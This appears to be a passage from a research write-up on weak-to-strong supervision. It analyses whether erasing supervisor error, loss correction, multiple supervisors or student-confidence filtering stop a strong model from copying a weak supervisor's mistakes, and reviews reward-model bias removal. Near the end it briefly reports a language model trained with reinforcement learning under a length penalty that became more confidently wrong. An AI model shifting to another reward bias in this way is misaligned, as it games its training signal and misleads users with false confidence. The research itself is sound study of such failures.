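*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tests this more directly, because it tries a biased component that also learns the signal. Its method, HEX, gives an image classifier a small component that counts which shades of grey occur next to each other. This captures texture but very little about shape. When the component was trained on digits from four datasets, a simple classifier could use its output to identify the dataset 69% to 74% of the time, but the digit only 14% to 16% of the time. When an ordinary one-layer network took the component's place, the classifier could identify the dataset 69% to 75% of the time and the digit 45% to 53% of the time.

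HEX then removes whatever the texture component can explain from the classifier's scores:

F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A

F_A holds the full classifier's scores for a batch of images, with one row per image and one column per class. F_G holds the scores when the classifier receives only the texture information. The formula predicts each column of F_A from F_G by linear regression and keeps the remainder, F_L, for training. Because HEX works on final scores, it removes at most one direction per class, whereas erasing activations would remove a thousand or more. The equivalent of HEX in weak-to-strong training would be to erase the supervisor's logits.

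HEX raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2% on PACS, which tests whether a classifier trained on some styles of image works on another, such as sketches. Here Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network first and then applied HEX while training only its top layers, which resembles training a head on frozen activations. On another dataset of office objects, HEX improved accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test images had unfamiliar backgrounds, but reduced it from 40.5% to 34.3% and from 40.0% to 37.8% when the backgrounds resembled those in training. Wang and colleagues regard these drops as a sign that HEX works, because ignoring the background should lower accuracy when it is still informative.

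HEX also depends on choosing a component that captures the right bias. When Bahng and colleagues ran it on Biased MNIST, where the bias is colour, it averaged 18.0% accuracy on random colours, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training.

In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the texture component with the ordinary one-layer network and tested it on pictures of animated faces. The background was correlated with the facial expression in training but not in the test, and as that correlation grew stronger, accuracy fell faster with the replacement than with the other methods. They believe that the replacement learned about expressions as well as backgrounds, so HEX removed both. But the replacement did best overall on digits when the added patterns were unrelated to the digit. A supervisor's errors, however, are correlated with its answers, as the backgrounds were with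 the expressions, and a supervisor that is right 80% of the time is far more like the one-layer network than like a component that counts shades of grey.

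## Does erasing a learned predictor of supervisor error leave the truth behind?

The supervisor's identity, labels and activations all mix what the supervisor gets right with what it gets wrong. We could instead try to erase only the mistakes.

We collect gold labels for a sample of items and compare them with the weak labels to find the supervisor's errors. We train a classifier on this sample to estimate, from the item, how likely the supervisor is to be wrong. We then run this error predictor on the remaining training items, which have only weak labels. Finally, we erase its output from the student's representation and train the student on the weak labels as usual.

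Fitting LEACE directly on the marked items would avoid the need for a predictor, but a few hundred items would give a noisy estimate. An adversary would ideally have a value for every training item. The predictor supplies those values, but they are guesses. It helps to start with a perfect predictor, whose output equals the supervisor error e.

### Why error looks like the right target

In the running example, the supervisor makes 100 mistakes on true yeses and 100 on true noes. Half of its 200 errors are truly yes, and so are half of the 800 items it gets right. Whether the supervisor erred is therefore independent of the right answer, so erasing e sets no limit on accuracy. For the same supervisor, requiring full independence from the weak label w capped accuracy at 70%.

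Training on the weak labels also seems to favor correct answers. As before, a student that can compute the gold label y but can't predict where the supervisor errs fits the weak labels best by answering y, which scores 100%. Erasing e is meant to make the supervisor's systematic errors as unpredictable to the student as random ones.

### A perfect imitator passes too

This argument wrongly assumes that a student with no information about e has to rely on y. The student could rely on w instead, which on its own also carries no information about e. The supervisor is wrong on 100 of the 500 items it labels yes and on 100 of the 500 it labels no. If a student copies every weak label, its answers are therefore independent of the supervisor's errors, but it scores 80%, for a PGR of 0.

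He and colleagues describe the same problem with two independent fair coin flips. If we record only whether the flips differ, the record says nothing about either flip, but anyone who knows one flip can use the record to work out the other. In the running example, the flips are the gold label and the error, and the record is the weak label. (Errors are rarer than heads, but w is still independent of e.)

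Full erasure can therefore succeed with either y or w left in the representation, but not both, because comparing them reveals every error. Training on weak labels favours w, which fits them perfectly. An adversary can't predict e from w, so it doesn't push the student towards y.

Linear erasure doesn't even get that far. Both y and w average zero on the supervisor's errors and zero everywhere else, so

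Cov(y, e) = 0

Cov(w, e) = 0

The condition that LEACE enforces already holds, so LEACE returns the representation unchanged. The student then copies w as before. A linear error predictor trained on y and w would fail for the same reason and predict a 20% chance of error for every item. A predictor with a hidden layer could learn to check whether y and w differ and so predict errors perfectly, but linearly erasing its output would still leave the representation unchanged.

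An ordinary check can miss much of the information left after erasure, as face-image experiments by He and colleagues show. After LEACE, a linear probe for the erased attribute performed exactly at chance on the fitting data. But on new images with the same task label, an attacker given the label detected the attribute with an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the vision model. The attacker could be non-linear, so some of this gap comes from the limits of linear erasure.

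Testing whether e can be predicted from the representation and the gold label together detects a student that imitates the weak supervisor, because comparing the weak label with the gold label reveals every error.

The covariance between w and e is zero only because two effects cancel. Among true yeses, every error is a no label, and among true noes, every error is a yes label. If true yeses are rare, these effects no longer cancel. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 items are truly yes, and the supervisor is still right on 80% of each kind. It makes 20 mistakes on true yeses and 180 on true noes, so 69% of its yes labels are wrong but only 3% of its no labels are. Now w is strongly correlated with e, while y is still uncorrelated with it. LEACE removes w and keeps y, and a student trained on the weak labels scores 100%.

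This suggests fitting the eraser on an unbalanced sample even if the training set is balanced. In the running example, an eraser fitted on a sample with 10% true yeses would turn (y, w) into (y, 0.6y), leaving the student with information only about the truth. But this calculation uses two clean numbers, and it works only if the supervisor is equally accurate on true yeses and true noes.

### Recording the direction of the error

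We could also erase the signed error, w − y, which distinguishes a false yes from a false no. Unlike e, it does covary with both numbers in the representation:

Cov(y, w − y) = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4

Cov(w, w − y) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

LEACE removes the difference between y and w and replaces each of them with their average, (y + w) / 2.

| Value of (y + w) / 2 | Supervisor answers yes | Supervisor answers no |
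|---|---|---|
| Truly yes | 1 (400 items) | 0 (100 items) |
| Truly no | 0 (100 items) | −1 (400 items) |

A head trained on the weak labels gets the 800 items on the diagonal right. The other 200 all have the value 0, so the head can't separate them. Breaking those ties at random gets about 100 of them right, for a total score of 90%. This is halfway between the supervisor's score and a gold-trained student's, so the PGR is 0.5. Answering yes to every tie would give the same score, because half of the tied items are truly yes.

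The other half of the gap can't be recovered, because false yeses and false noes now look identical. Even a non-linear head trained on gold labels couldn't do better than 90%. For the same reason, trainable layers after the erasure can't relearn to copy the supervisor.

Full independence from the signed error has the same limit. The student would have to predict yes at the same rate on the 100 false yeses, which are all truly no, and the 100 false noes, which are all truly yes. Whatever that rate is, it gets 100 of these 200 cases wrong. At 30%, for example, it gets 30 wrong in the first group and 70 in the second.

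The PGR of 0.5 depends on a representation that contains only exact copies of y and w. Suppose the student's copy of w includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear head trained on the weak labels with squared loss then scores about 87% without any erasure, because the noise stops it from copying the supervisor closely. Erasing the signed error raises the score to 88%, a gain of less than 1 point, compared with 10 points when the copy of w was exact.

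### Errors that all go one way

Many supervisors make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A lenient grader, for example, passes bad answers but rarely fails good ones. Suppose the supervisor recognises every true yes but says yes to 40% of the true noes. On 500 true yeses and 500 true noes, it makes 200 mistakes, all on the noes, so it is 80% accurate.

Erasing its errors now destroys correct knowledge, because every error is truly no. None of the 200 errors is truly yes, compared with 500 of the other 800 items, or 62.5%. The general accuracy limit gives

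accuracy ≤ 1 − 0.2 × 0.625 = 87.5%

The student's answers will reveal where the supervisor erred unless it also answers yes on 62.5% of those errors. Doing so produces 125 mistakes, so its PGR can be at most 0.375.

However, the imitator no longer passes. The supervisor answers yes on all of its errors but on only 62.5% of the other items, so the answers of a student that copies it help predict where the supervisor erred. Under full independence, the student that best fits the weak labels is correct wherever the supervisor is and also correctly answers no on 75 of the supervisor's 200 errors, so it reaches the 87.5% limit.

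Linear erasure is less successful. It forces the head's average score on the errors to equal its average over all items. The errors all have the same representation here, so each gets that average score. With labels of +1 and −1, the average weak label is 0.4, so the head labels every error +1 and the student scores 80%.

But the head now gives true yeses a score of 1.15 and the errors 0.4, whereas without erasure it would give both a score of 1. If we used a few gold labels to set the cutoff at around 0.8, the student would be 100% accurate.

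When every mistake is a false yes, the signed error is twice e, so recording the direction of the error adds no information. The table shows how a student trained on weak labels scores in each case, assuming yes and no are equally common.

| Erased concept | Type of erasure | Even errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Linear | 80% | 80% |
| Error | Full independence | 80% | 87.5% |
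| Signed error | Linear | 90% | 80% |
| Signed error | Full independence | 90% | 87.5% |

### A trained classifier picks up more than the concept

These calculations assume that we know exactly where the supervisor erred. In practice, we would rely on a trained classifier to find the errors, and *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that such a classifier can be a poor guide to what an eraser should remove.

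Kumar and colleagues assume very favourable conditions for the classifier. The representation keeps the main-task features separate from the concept features, and the concept features alone can predict the concept perfectly. The classifier is linear, and training places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest items. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on perfectly separable data if trained long enough.) They prove that this classifier will still use the task features if those features also separate the concept among the items nearest the ideal boundary.

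Suppose the task is to predict someone's profession and the concept to erase is gender, which is the example Kumar and colleagues use for illustration. Four people have these representations, where the sign of each number gives the person's profession or gender:

| Person | Profession number | Gender number | Profession minus gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 3 | −4 |
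| D | 1 | −3 | 4 |

A classifier that uses only the gender number classifies all four people correctly, and the nearest people, A and B, are 1 unit from its boundary. A classifier that weights both numbers equally is also correct for everyone, but all four people are 1.41 units from its boundary, so training selects it. If we project out the direction it uses, only the last column remains. A and B then look identical despite having different professions, and most of the difference between C and D comes from gender.

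LEACE would avoid this mistake because it works from averages over everyone. The average profession number is zero for both genders, so LEACE would remove only the gender number. But if profession and gender were correlated overall, it would remove some of the information about profession too.

Kumar and colleagues apply their result to iterative null-space projection (INLP), an older eraser that projects out one classifier's direction after another. They prove that the first step can mix task and concept features, and that later steps can't undo this because a projection isn't reversible. Each further step can also shrink what is left, until no information about the task remains.

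Kumar and colleagues also prove that an adversary can fail to remove a concept. An encoder that still uses the concept can leave the adversary no more accurate than a perfectly clean encoder would, while separating the task classes by a wider margin. Under further assumptions, training favors the encoder that uses the concept. The proofs assume a frozen starting representation and linear layers, so they also ran experiments without those restrictions.

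For the INLP tests, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The concept therefore couldn't help the classifier predict the task label during training, so a good eraser should have left its accuracy unchanged. They then ran INLP on datasets in which the task label and the concept agreed on between half of the examples (no correlation) and nearly all of them.

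On MNLI, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated at all, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. The final layer was frozen in these tests, but retraining it after every step led to a similar drop.

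Stopping INLP earlier didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept to erase was sentence length, with labels that matched on 80% of examples. By the time accuracy began to fall, INLP had made a clean classifier depend on sentence length. Changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

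Adversarial training did somewhat better on MNLI, where it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words, but none of the adversary strengths Kumar and colleagues tried eliminated that reliance. On the Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. On MNLI and the synthetic data, adversarial training made initially clean classifiers begin to use the concept.

The collapse to random guessing probably overstates the danger for LEACE, which removes only one direction for a yes/no concept. But Kumar and colleagues' experiments had concept labels for every example, whereas erasing predicted error relies on labels from the error predictor. If the predictor has learned something other than error, LEACE will erase that instead.

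Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that this could easily happen without anyone noticing. They trained probes to find the concept in the representations of clean classifiers, which shouldn't contain it. The probes scored about 50% when the task and concept were uncorrelated, but their accuracy rose with the correlation because they used the task features. In the one-sided example, 700 of the 1,000 items have either a true answer of yes and a correct weak label, or a true answer of no and a wrong weak label. An error predictor could therefore do better than chance by learning the right answer, which is what we want the student to keep.

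### Predicting difficulty or topic instead

Even if errors are unrelated to the right answer, they are usually more common on hard items. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 items are hard, and the supervisor is right on half of those and on all 600 easy ones. A predictor that only recognises hard items would have a high AUROC, 0.875, even though it can't separate the 200 hard items the supervisor got wrong from the 200 it got right. Erasing the predictor's output removes the student's information about which items are hard, but the student still has w and can copy every mistake.

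Erasing difficulty does no harm if hard and easy items are equally likely to have yes as the correct answer. Erasing a topic is more likely to reduce accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is worse at history than at science, and the items are statements to judge true or false, half from each subject. If 60% of the science statements and 40% of the history statements are true, a student whose answers are fully independent of the subject can be at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% accurate. The student could still copy the supervisor's mistakes within each subject, unless copying them requires information about the topic, as with the supervisor that misjudged only phone reviews.

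Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a predictor can do using only such shortcuts. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer factual questions correctly. One predictor used the model's activations. Another used only an embedding of the question from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to hold much factual knowledge and had no access to Llama.

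On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the predictor using activations had an AUROC of 0.89 and the small encoder 0.83. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested the predictors on different topics, these scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, so the small encoder had mostly learned which topics the model was bad at. On five other datasets, where training and test topics were not separated, the small encoder scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Seo and colleagues also point out that predictors can use the format of a question, since a model that guesses is right more often when there are only two options.

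A predictor trained on activations doesn't necessarily learn to detect the errors either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states could predict correctness better than prompt features, including a question category closely tied to difficulty. The hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the noise. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes predicted how hard a question was for humans (scores of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64).

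A predictor may also stop working on subjects it wasn't trained on. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations, taken before it began writing, to predict whether its answer would be right. The probes generalised less well to questions that required mathematical reasoning. If our gold labels cover only some subjects, the error predictor's output on the others could be mostly noise.

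One way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76. On a second set of 1,164 questions, simple features of the question and the model's confidence predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. But when two answers to the same question were compared, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 such pairs, and a language model that read the same text did about as well.

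This comparison shows that a predictor can detect more than difficulty, but it doesn't isolate the errors that matter for erasure. The student sees only the item, so it can learn the mistakes that the supervisor makes every time, but not those that vary between attempts. To check whether a predictor finds the consistent mistakes, we would have to compare different items on the same topic and of similar difficulty, some of which the supervisor always gets wrong.

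## Where can labels for supervisor error come from?

An error predictor learns from examples of the supervisor being wrong, and the surest way to find them is to compare weak labels with gold ones. If the supervisor's error rate is r, n randomly chosen gold items contain about n × r errors. With 200 gold labels, we would find about 40 errors if the supervisor is 80% accurate but only about 10 if it is 95% accurate, and in the second case the actual count could easily be 5 or 15. Collecting 100 errors takes about 500 gold labels at 80% accuracy and 2,000 at 95%. To record the direction of each error, we also have to split the errors into false yeses and false noes.

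### How far a few hundred gold labels go

Fitting LEACE to supervisor error means estimating how the average representation of the errors differs from the average of everything else. Suppose the representation has d coordinates, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Sampling noise then adds a random vector to the estimate, and its expected squared length is about

noise² ≈ d / (n × r × (1 − r))

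With 4,096 coordinates, 200 gold labels and an 80% accurate supervisor, the formula gives 4,096 / 32 = 128. If the true difference between the errors and the other items is one standard deviation in a single direction, the noise is about 11 times as long as that difference. For a 95% accurate supervisor, it is about 21 times as long. We could improve the estimate by dropping directions in which the activations barely vary, or by training a heavily regularised predictor instead, but the formula shows why an accurate supervisor's errors are hard to learn.

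The product r × (1 − r) is largest when r is one half, as it is for the gold label when yes and no are equally common. The same 200 gold labels therefore give a more precise estimate of the truth direction than of the error direction. To estimate the error direction equally well, we would need about 1.6 times as many gold labels if the supervisor is 80% accurate, and more than 5 times as many if it is 95% accurate.

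The gold items also have to be ones the supervisor wasn't trained on, because a fine-tuned model usually does much better on its own training items. If the supervisor gets 98% of those right and 80% of new ones, it will make about 4 errors on 200 training items, compared with 40 on 200 new ones. A predictor fitted to the training items will then learn that the supervisor is almost never wrong. Those 4 errors are also likely to be unusual, since the supervisor made them even after training on the answers.

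When reusing data from other experiments, it is easy to overlook that some of the supervisor's labels may be on items it was trained on. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained their supervisor on 8,000 gold items, then collected its labels on those items and on up to 50,500 new ones. That was reasonable for comparing labelling costs, but anyone studying the supervisor's errors would have to leave out the 8,000 training items.

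If people can supply gold labels only for easy items, those items may contain too few supervisor errors to learn from. A supervisor that gets every easy item right makes no errors, and one that gets 98% right makes 4 in 200, which may be careless slips unrelated to its mistakes on hard items. Easy gold labels can still train the student directly, or train a head after we erase the weak label, but they can't train a predictor of mistakes that occur only on hard items.

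We could find more errors per gold label by choosing items the supervisor is unsure about. If it is wrong on 40% of those, 200 gold labels yield 80 errors. But the sample would then contain few confident mistakes, and the predictor may learn to detect uncertainty instead of error. *Trust Functions* cites earlier findings that confident mistakes can disrupt a student's training when the new items differ from the supervisor's training data. Its method therefore judges each weak label from internal activations instead of output confidence.

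### Training the student on the gold labels

Any gold label we use to find errors could have been used to train the student instead. Mallen and Belrose measured how much that helps, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They priced gold labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10, trained the student first on weak labels and then on gold ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. These prices only set the ratio between the two, as real gold labels can cost far more. The table shows averages over three language tasks.

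| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

Weak labels were the better buy on a very small budget, while gold labels alone were enough on a large one. An error predictor would be most useful in between, where we have many weak labels and a few gold ones. At $257, the best mix contained about 90 to 160 gold labels. An 80% accurate supervisor would make about 18 to 32 errors on that many items. The predictor would have to learn from those errors, and using all the gold labels to train it would leave none for training the student.

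Mallen and Belrose also improved on this simple method without buying more labels. With a $65 budget, adding two weakly labelled examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. With a $257 budget, using the gold labels on items the student was unsure about after training on weak labels raised it from 77% to 79%, although the error bars overlap.

Direct training may need fewer gold labels as students become stronger. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Mallen and Belrose found that 256 to 1,024 gold labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew but brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten labels, though this comparison is loose because OpenAI's fine-tuning service works differently and the model had already had extra training. If the trend holds, the students that people most want to debias will also learn the most from a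 few gold labels. Mallen and Belrose didn't test whether this works for tasks that demand more than 99% accuracy.

### Correcting the loss

We can also use a few gold labels to estimate how often the supervisor confuses one answer with another. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) do this with Gold Loss Correction in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. They first train a classifier on the weak labels, run it on the gold items and average its predictions for each true class. The averages form a matrix C, whose (i, j) entry estimates how often an item of true class i gets weak label j. They then train a new model to predict the true class. On weakly labeled items, they use C to convert the model's prediction into a predicted weak label before computing the loss. On gold items, they compute the loss directly.

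For our 80% accurate supervisor, a student that assigns 90% probability to yes would predict a weak label of yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The loss then penalizes the student less for being confident where the supervisor is wrong.

This takes few gold labels because a yes/no task has only two error rates to estimate, instead of thousands of coordinates. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on a film-review dataset with about 390 gold labels, 5% of the total. When the wrong labels were flipped to a different class, the average error over the full range of noise levels was 45.4% for training on the gold labels alone, 50.2% for training on all labels without correction, and 24.9% for Gold Loss Correction. With 25% gold labels, the figures were 26.1%, 48.7% and 21.7%, so the correction improved less on training with gold labels alone once there was enough gold data to train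 on directly.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues made their wrong labels by changing correct ones at random, with probabilities that depended only on the true class, so nothing else in an item could reveal whether its label was wrong. When a student can predict the supervisor's answer, copying it can still give a lower corrected loss than answering correctly. In the running example, the average corrected loss is 0.22 for a student that copies the weak label w and 0.50 for one that answers with the gold label y. The correction handles errors that are random within a class, but not the systematic ones that erasure is meant to remove. Training directly on the gold items offsets this a little, though Hendrycks and colleagues found that most of their gains came from the matrix.

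### Choosing when to stop

Gold labels can also be useful without training on them. For instance, they can be used to decide when to stop training the student, before it learns more of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues compared stopping when accuracy on gold labels peaked with stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked. On the language benchmarks, stopping by gold labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher.

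Stopping this way and training an error predictor on gold labels both break the rule that weak-to-strong training uses no gold labels, so the two methods should be compared on equal terms. The gain from early stopping also depends on how the student is trained. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping by gold labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points of PGR to plain training, but only about 5 when the loss also encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers.

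How many gold labels this takes depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose two saved versions of a student disagree on 10% of items and one is 2 points more accurate. With 200 gold labels, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points, so we could easily choose the wrong version. With 1,000 labels, it is 1 point. But a student that copies every weak label and one that always answers correctly differ on every supervisor error, so 20 random gold labels would almost certainly include an item on which they differ. A small gold set is therefore better for detecting a student that copies every label than for choosing exactly when to stop training. We could also use it to compare erased and unerased students, which we would need to do even if the erasure method required no gold labels.

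### When an error predictor could still be worth it

If we can train a good error predictor, we might do better to use it to clean the labels than to erase a concept from the representation. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 items in the running example, and the supervisor is wrong on 150 of them. Dropping the flagged items leaves 800 items, of which 750 (94%) have correct labels. Reversing the flagged labels instead keeps all 1,000 items and makes 90% of the labels correct. By comparison, the previous section showed that linearly erasing even a perfect record of supervisor error can leave the student at 80%. Cleaner labels don't guarantee a better student, because the 50 mistakes the predictor missed could be systematic. Still, erasure would look like the better use of the predictor only if the predictor were surprisingly poor.

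An error predictor makes more sense when the supervisor's mistakes have a simple cause but the task itself is complex. Suppose a supervisor calls a sentence pair a contradiction whenever it contains a negation word, and 20% of items contain one. If errors were unrelated to negation, the chance that 10 errors would all contain it is about one in ten million. Ten errors are therefore enough to discover this shortcut, though far too few to teach a student to recognise contradictions. We could then erase negation itself, which a program can label on every item.

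The cost is also easier to justify if the same supervisor labels many datasets, because we could reuse the predictor on all of them. On open-ended tasks, a reviewer may be able to tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, which gives us a label for supervisor error but no gold label to train the student on. Error labels don't have this advantage on yes/no tasks, where knowing that the supervisor is wrong tells us the correct answer.

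### Disagreement among supervisors

If we have more than one supervisor, we can look for errors where they disagree, without gold labels. Suppose supervisors A and B label the same 1,000 items. Each is right on 80% of the true yeses and 80% of the true noes, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 640 items, both wrong on 40, and disagree on 320. Those disagreements include 160 of A's 200 errors, but we can't tell from a disagreement alone which supervisor is wrong.

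We can turn this into a target concept by subtracting B's label from A's. Each label is the truth plus that supervisor's signed error, so the truth cancels:

w_A − w_B = (signed error of A) − (signed error of B)

Suppose the student's representation contains y, w_A and w_B. Erasing the difference between w_A and w_B with LEACE leaves y unchanged and replaces both supervisors' labels with their average, which is zero on the 320 examples where they disagree. A linear head trained on A's labels then relies on the average, so its predictions on those examples depend on how much weight it gives to y. Without regularisation, that weight is zero, and guessing at random on those examples gives 80% accuracy overall. But even a slight penalty on large weights makes the weight on y positive, so the student gets all 320 right and scores 96%.

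This is much better than linear erasure of A's error record, but the eraser isn't really necessary, because training on the average of the two labels, with the same slight penalty, also gives 96%. The method also needs supervisors of similar accuracy. If A were much better than B, the difference between their labels would correlate with the truth, and erasing it would remove some of the truth.

The 4% of items that the student still gets wrong are the 40 on which both supervisors make the same mistake. Comparing the supervisors' labels can't identify these items or show how many there are. For example, two supervisors would disagree on 20% of items if each were wrong on 10% and never on the same ones, but also if each were wrong on 30% and they made the same mistake on 20%. Adding more supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes, and supervisors trained on similar data may not.

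*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about students that learn from two imperfect datasets, one from a source task and one weakly labelled on the target task. If both datasets are biased, mixing them generally won't produce an estimate that approaches the truth as the data grows. The same applies to combining supervisors whose errors overlap.

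### The student's confidence

A strong student's activations may already indicate when its supervisor is wrong, so we could treat the student's disagreement with a weak label as a sign of error. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Before fine-tuning the student, the team trained simple probes on its middle-layer activations to predict the weak labels. One was a logistic regression, and another gave each item the average label of its 50 nearest neighbours. The team deliberately made both too simple to fit every weak label, hoping they would follow what the student already represented well and miss the supervisor's odd mistakes.

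The team then dropped the 10% of training items on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label, and trained the student on the rest. In another experiment, they kept every item but replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both approaches did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they sometimes did better on individual datasets. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the regularisation didn't clearly help. The team also used a trained student to relabel its own data and then trained a fresh copy, repeating this twice, but that didn't clearly help either. Their changes to the loss function did little better.

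A likely reason is that the probes learned from the same weak labels. If a mistake is systematic and the student's activations represent its cause, the probe learns the mistake and agrees with the supervisor. The probe disagrees mainly on isolated mistakes, which the student might not have learned anyway, and on correct labels for unusual items, which the student needs for training. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items, even a perfect filter that removes 10% of items would leave half the errors in place.

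Another explanation EleutherAI offers is that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The team also cautions that larger models might behave differently. Because results varied so much between datasets, they conclude that people would need a more reliable source of correct answers than ordinary human supervision to check whether a student had generalised correctly.

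Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had more success using gold labels from a different task. They had the student, Qwen 14B, answer science exam questions from ARC and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the student would know the answer to a question. On the new task, if the classifier gave a probability above 80%, they trained the student on the student's own answer. Otherwise, they used the weak label averaged with the labels of similar items, a method they call graph smoothing.

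The table shows PGR as a percentage, with a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen as the supervisor. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions that need common sense.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Smoothing, without ARC | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Weak labels, with ARC as a side task | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
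| Student's own answers where the classifier is confident | 67.0 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| Own answers and smoothing | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

The full method did best on all three tasks. But on SciQ and BoolQ, training the student on ARC's gold labels as a side task, without using them to choose between answers, produced at least two thirds of the gain over weak labels. Smoothing alone did nearly as well on those tasks without any gold labels. Selection made a clearer difference on CosmosQA. These results support using the student's knowledge, but much of the benefit can come from simply training on some gold labels.

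The classifier was less reliable on harder tasks. After training on ARC, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on GSM8K raised this to 0.69. An error predictor trained on gold labels from easy tasks could fail in the same way on the hard tasks where we need it.

If student and supervisor both learned a common misconception from their training data, the student will confidently agree with the wrong label, and neither EleutherAI's filter nor Lang, Huang and Li's classifier is likely to catch the error. The classifier's gold labels would help only if its training items included similar misconceptions.

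### Biases that people can name

We could name something that we think causes the supervisor's errors instead of finding individual errors. For example, if a supervisor prefers long answers, we can erase length, which we can measure without knowing which answers are correct.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five reward models, which score chatbot replies. To find the direction for a bias, they wrote pairs of replies that differed only in that respect, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". They subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from each activation h:

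h − (p · h) p

This is a perpendicular projection, and the reward model's final layer stayed frozen, so LEACE or SPLINCE might have given different results.

The projection reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five models. Before it was applied, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and every model preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. The projection also reduced the oldest model's bias towards long answers, lowering the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models penalised long answers instead, probably because their developers had tried to remove the original bias, and the projection reduced that penalty too. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and the projection reduced this in three of the five.

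Projection reduced accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% before any projection, 69.3% after the length or position projection, and unchanged after the uncertainty projection. Fein and colleagues describe these results as no worse than the original, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, so it wouldn't rule out a modest loss.

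They couldn't remove sycophancy as easily. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Projecting out agreement with the user reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions or had some other drawback. This is a familiar problem when erasing a concept correlated with the truth. They also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, and consider this bias too entangled with content for a simple linear fix.

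Other methods can target a named bias more narrowly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, removed reward models' preference for formatted text using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the formatting features without gold labels, by generating 500 pairs of replies with the same content, with and without formatting. They then switched off the 10 features that responded to formatting most strongly and consistently. Most formatting features were in the first few layers. On the hardest part of a benchmark designed to expose style bias, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average across six models.

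However, removing the bias we named may lead a model to rely on another. Some of the same researchers showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to earn high scores from a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for long replies from those scores. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left both confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change even with the penalty, so a test with only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

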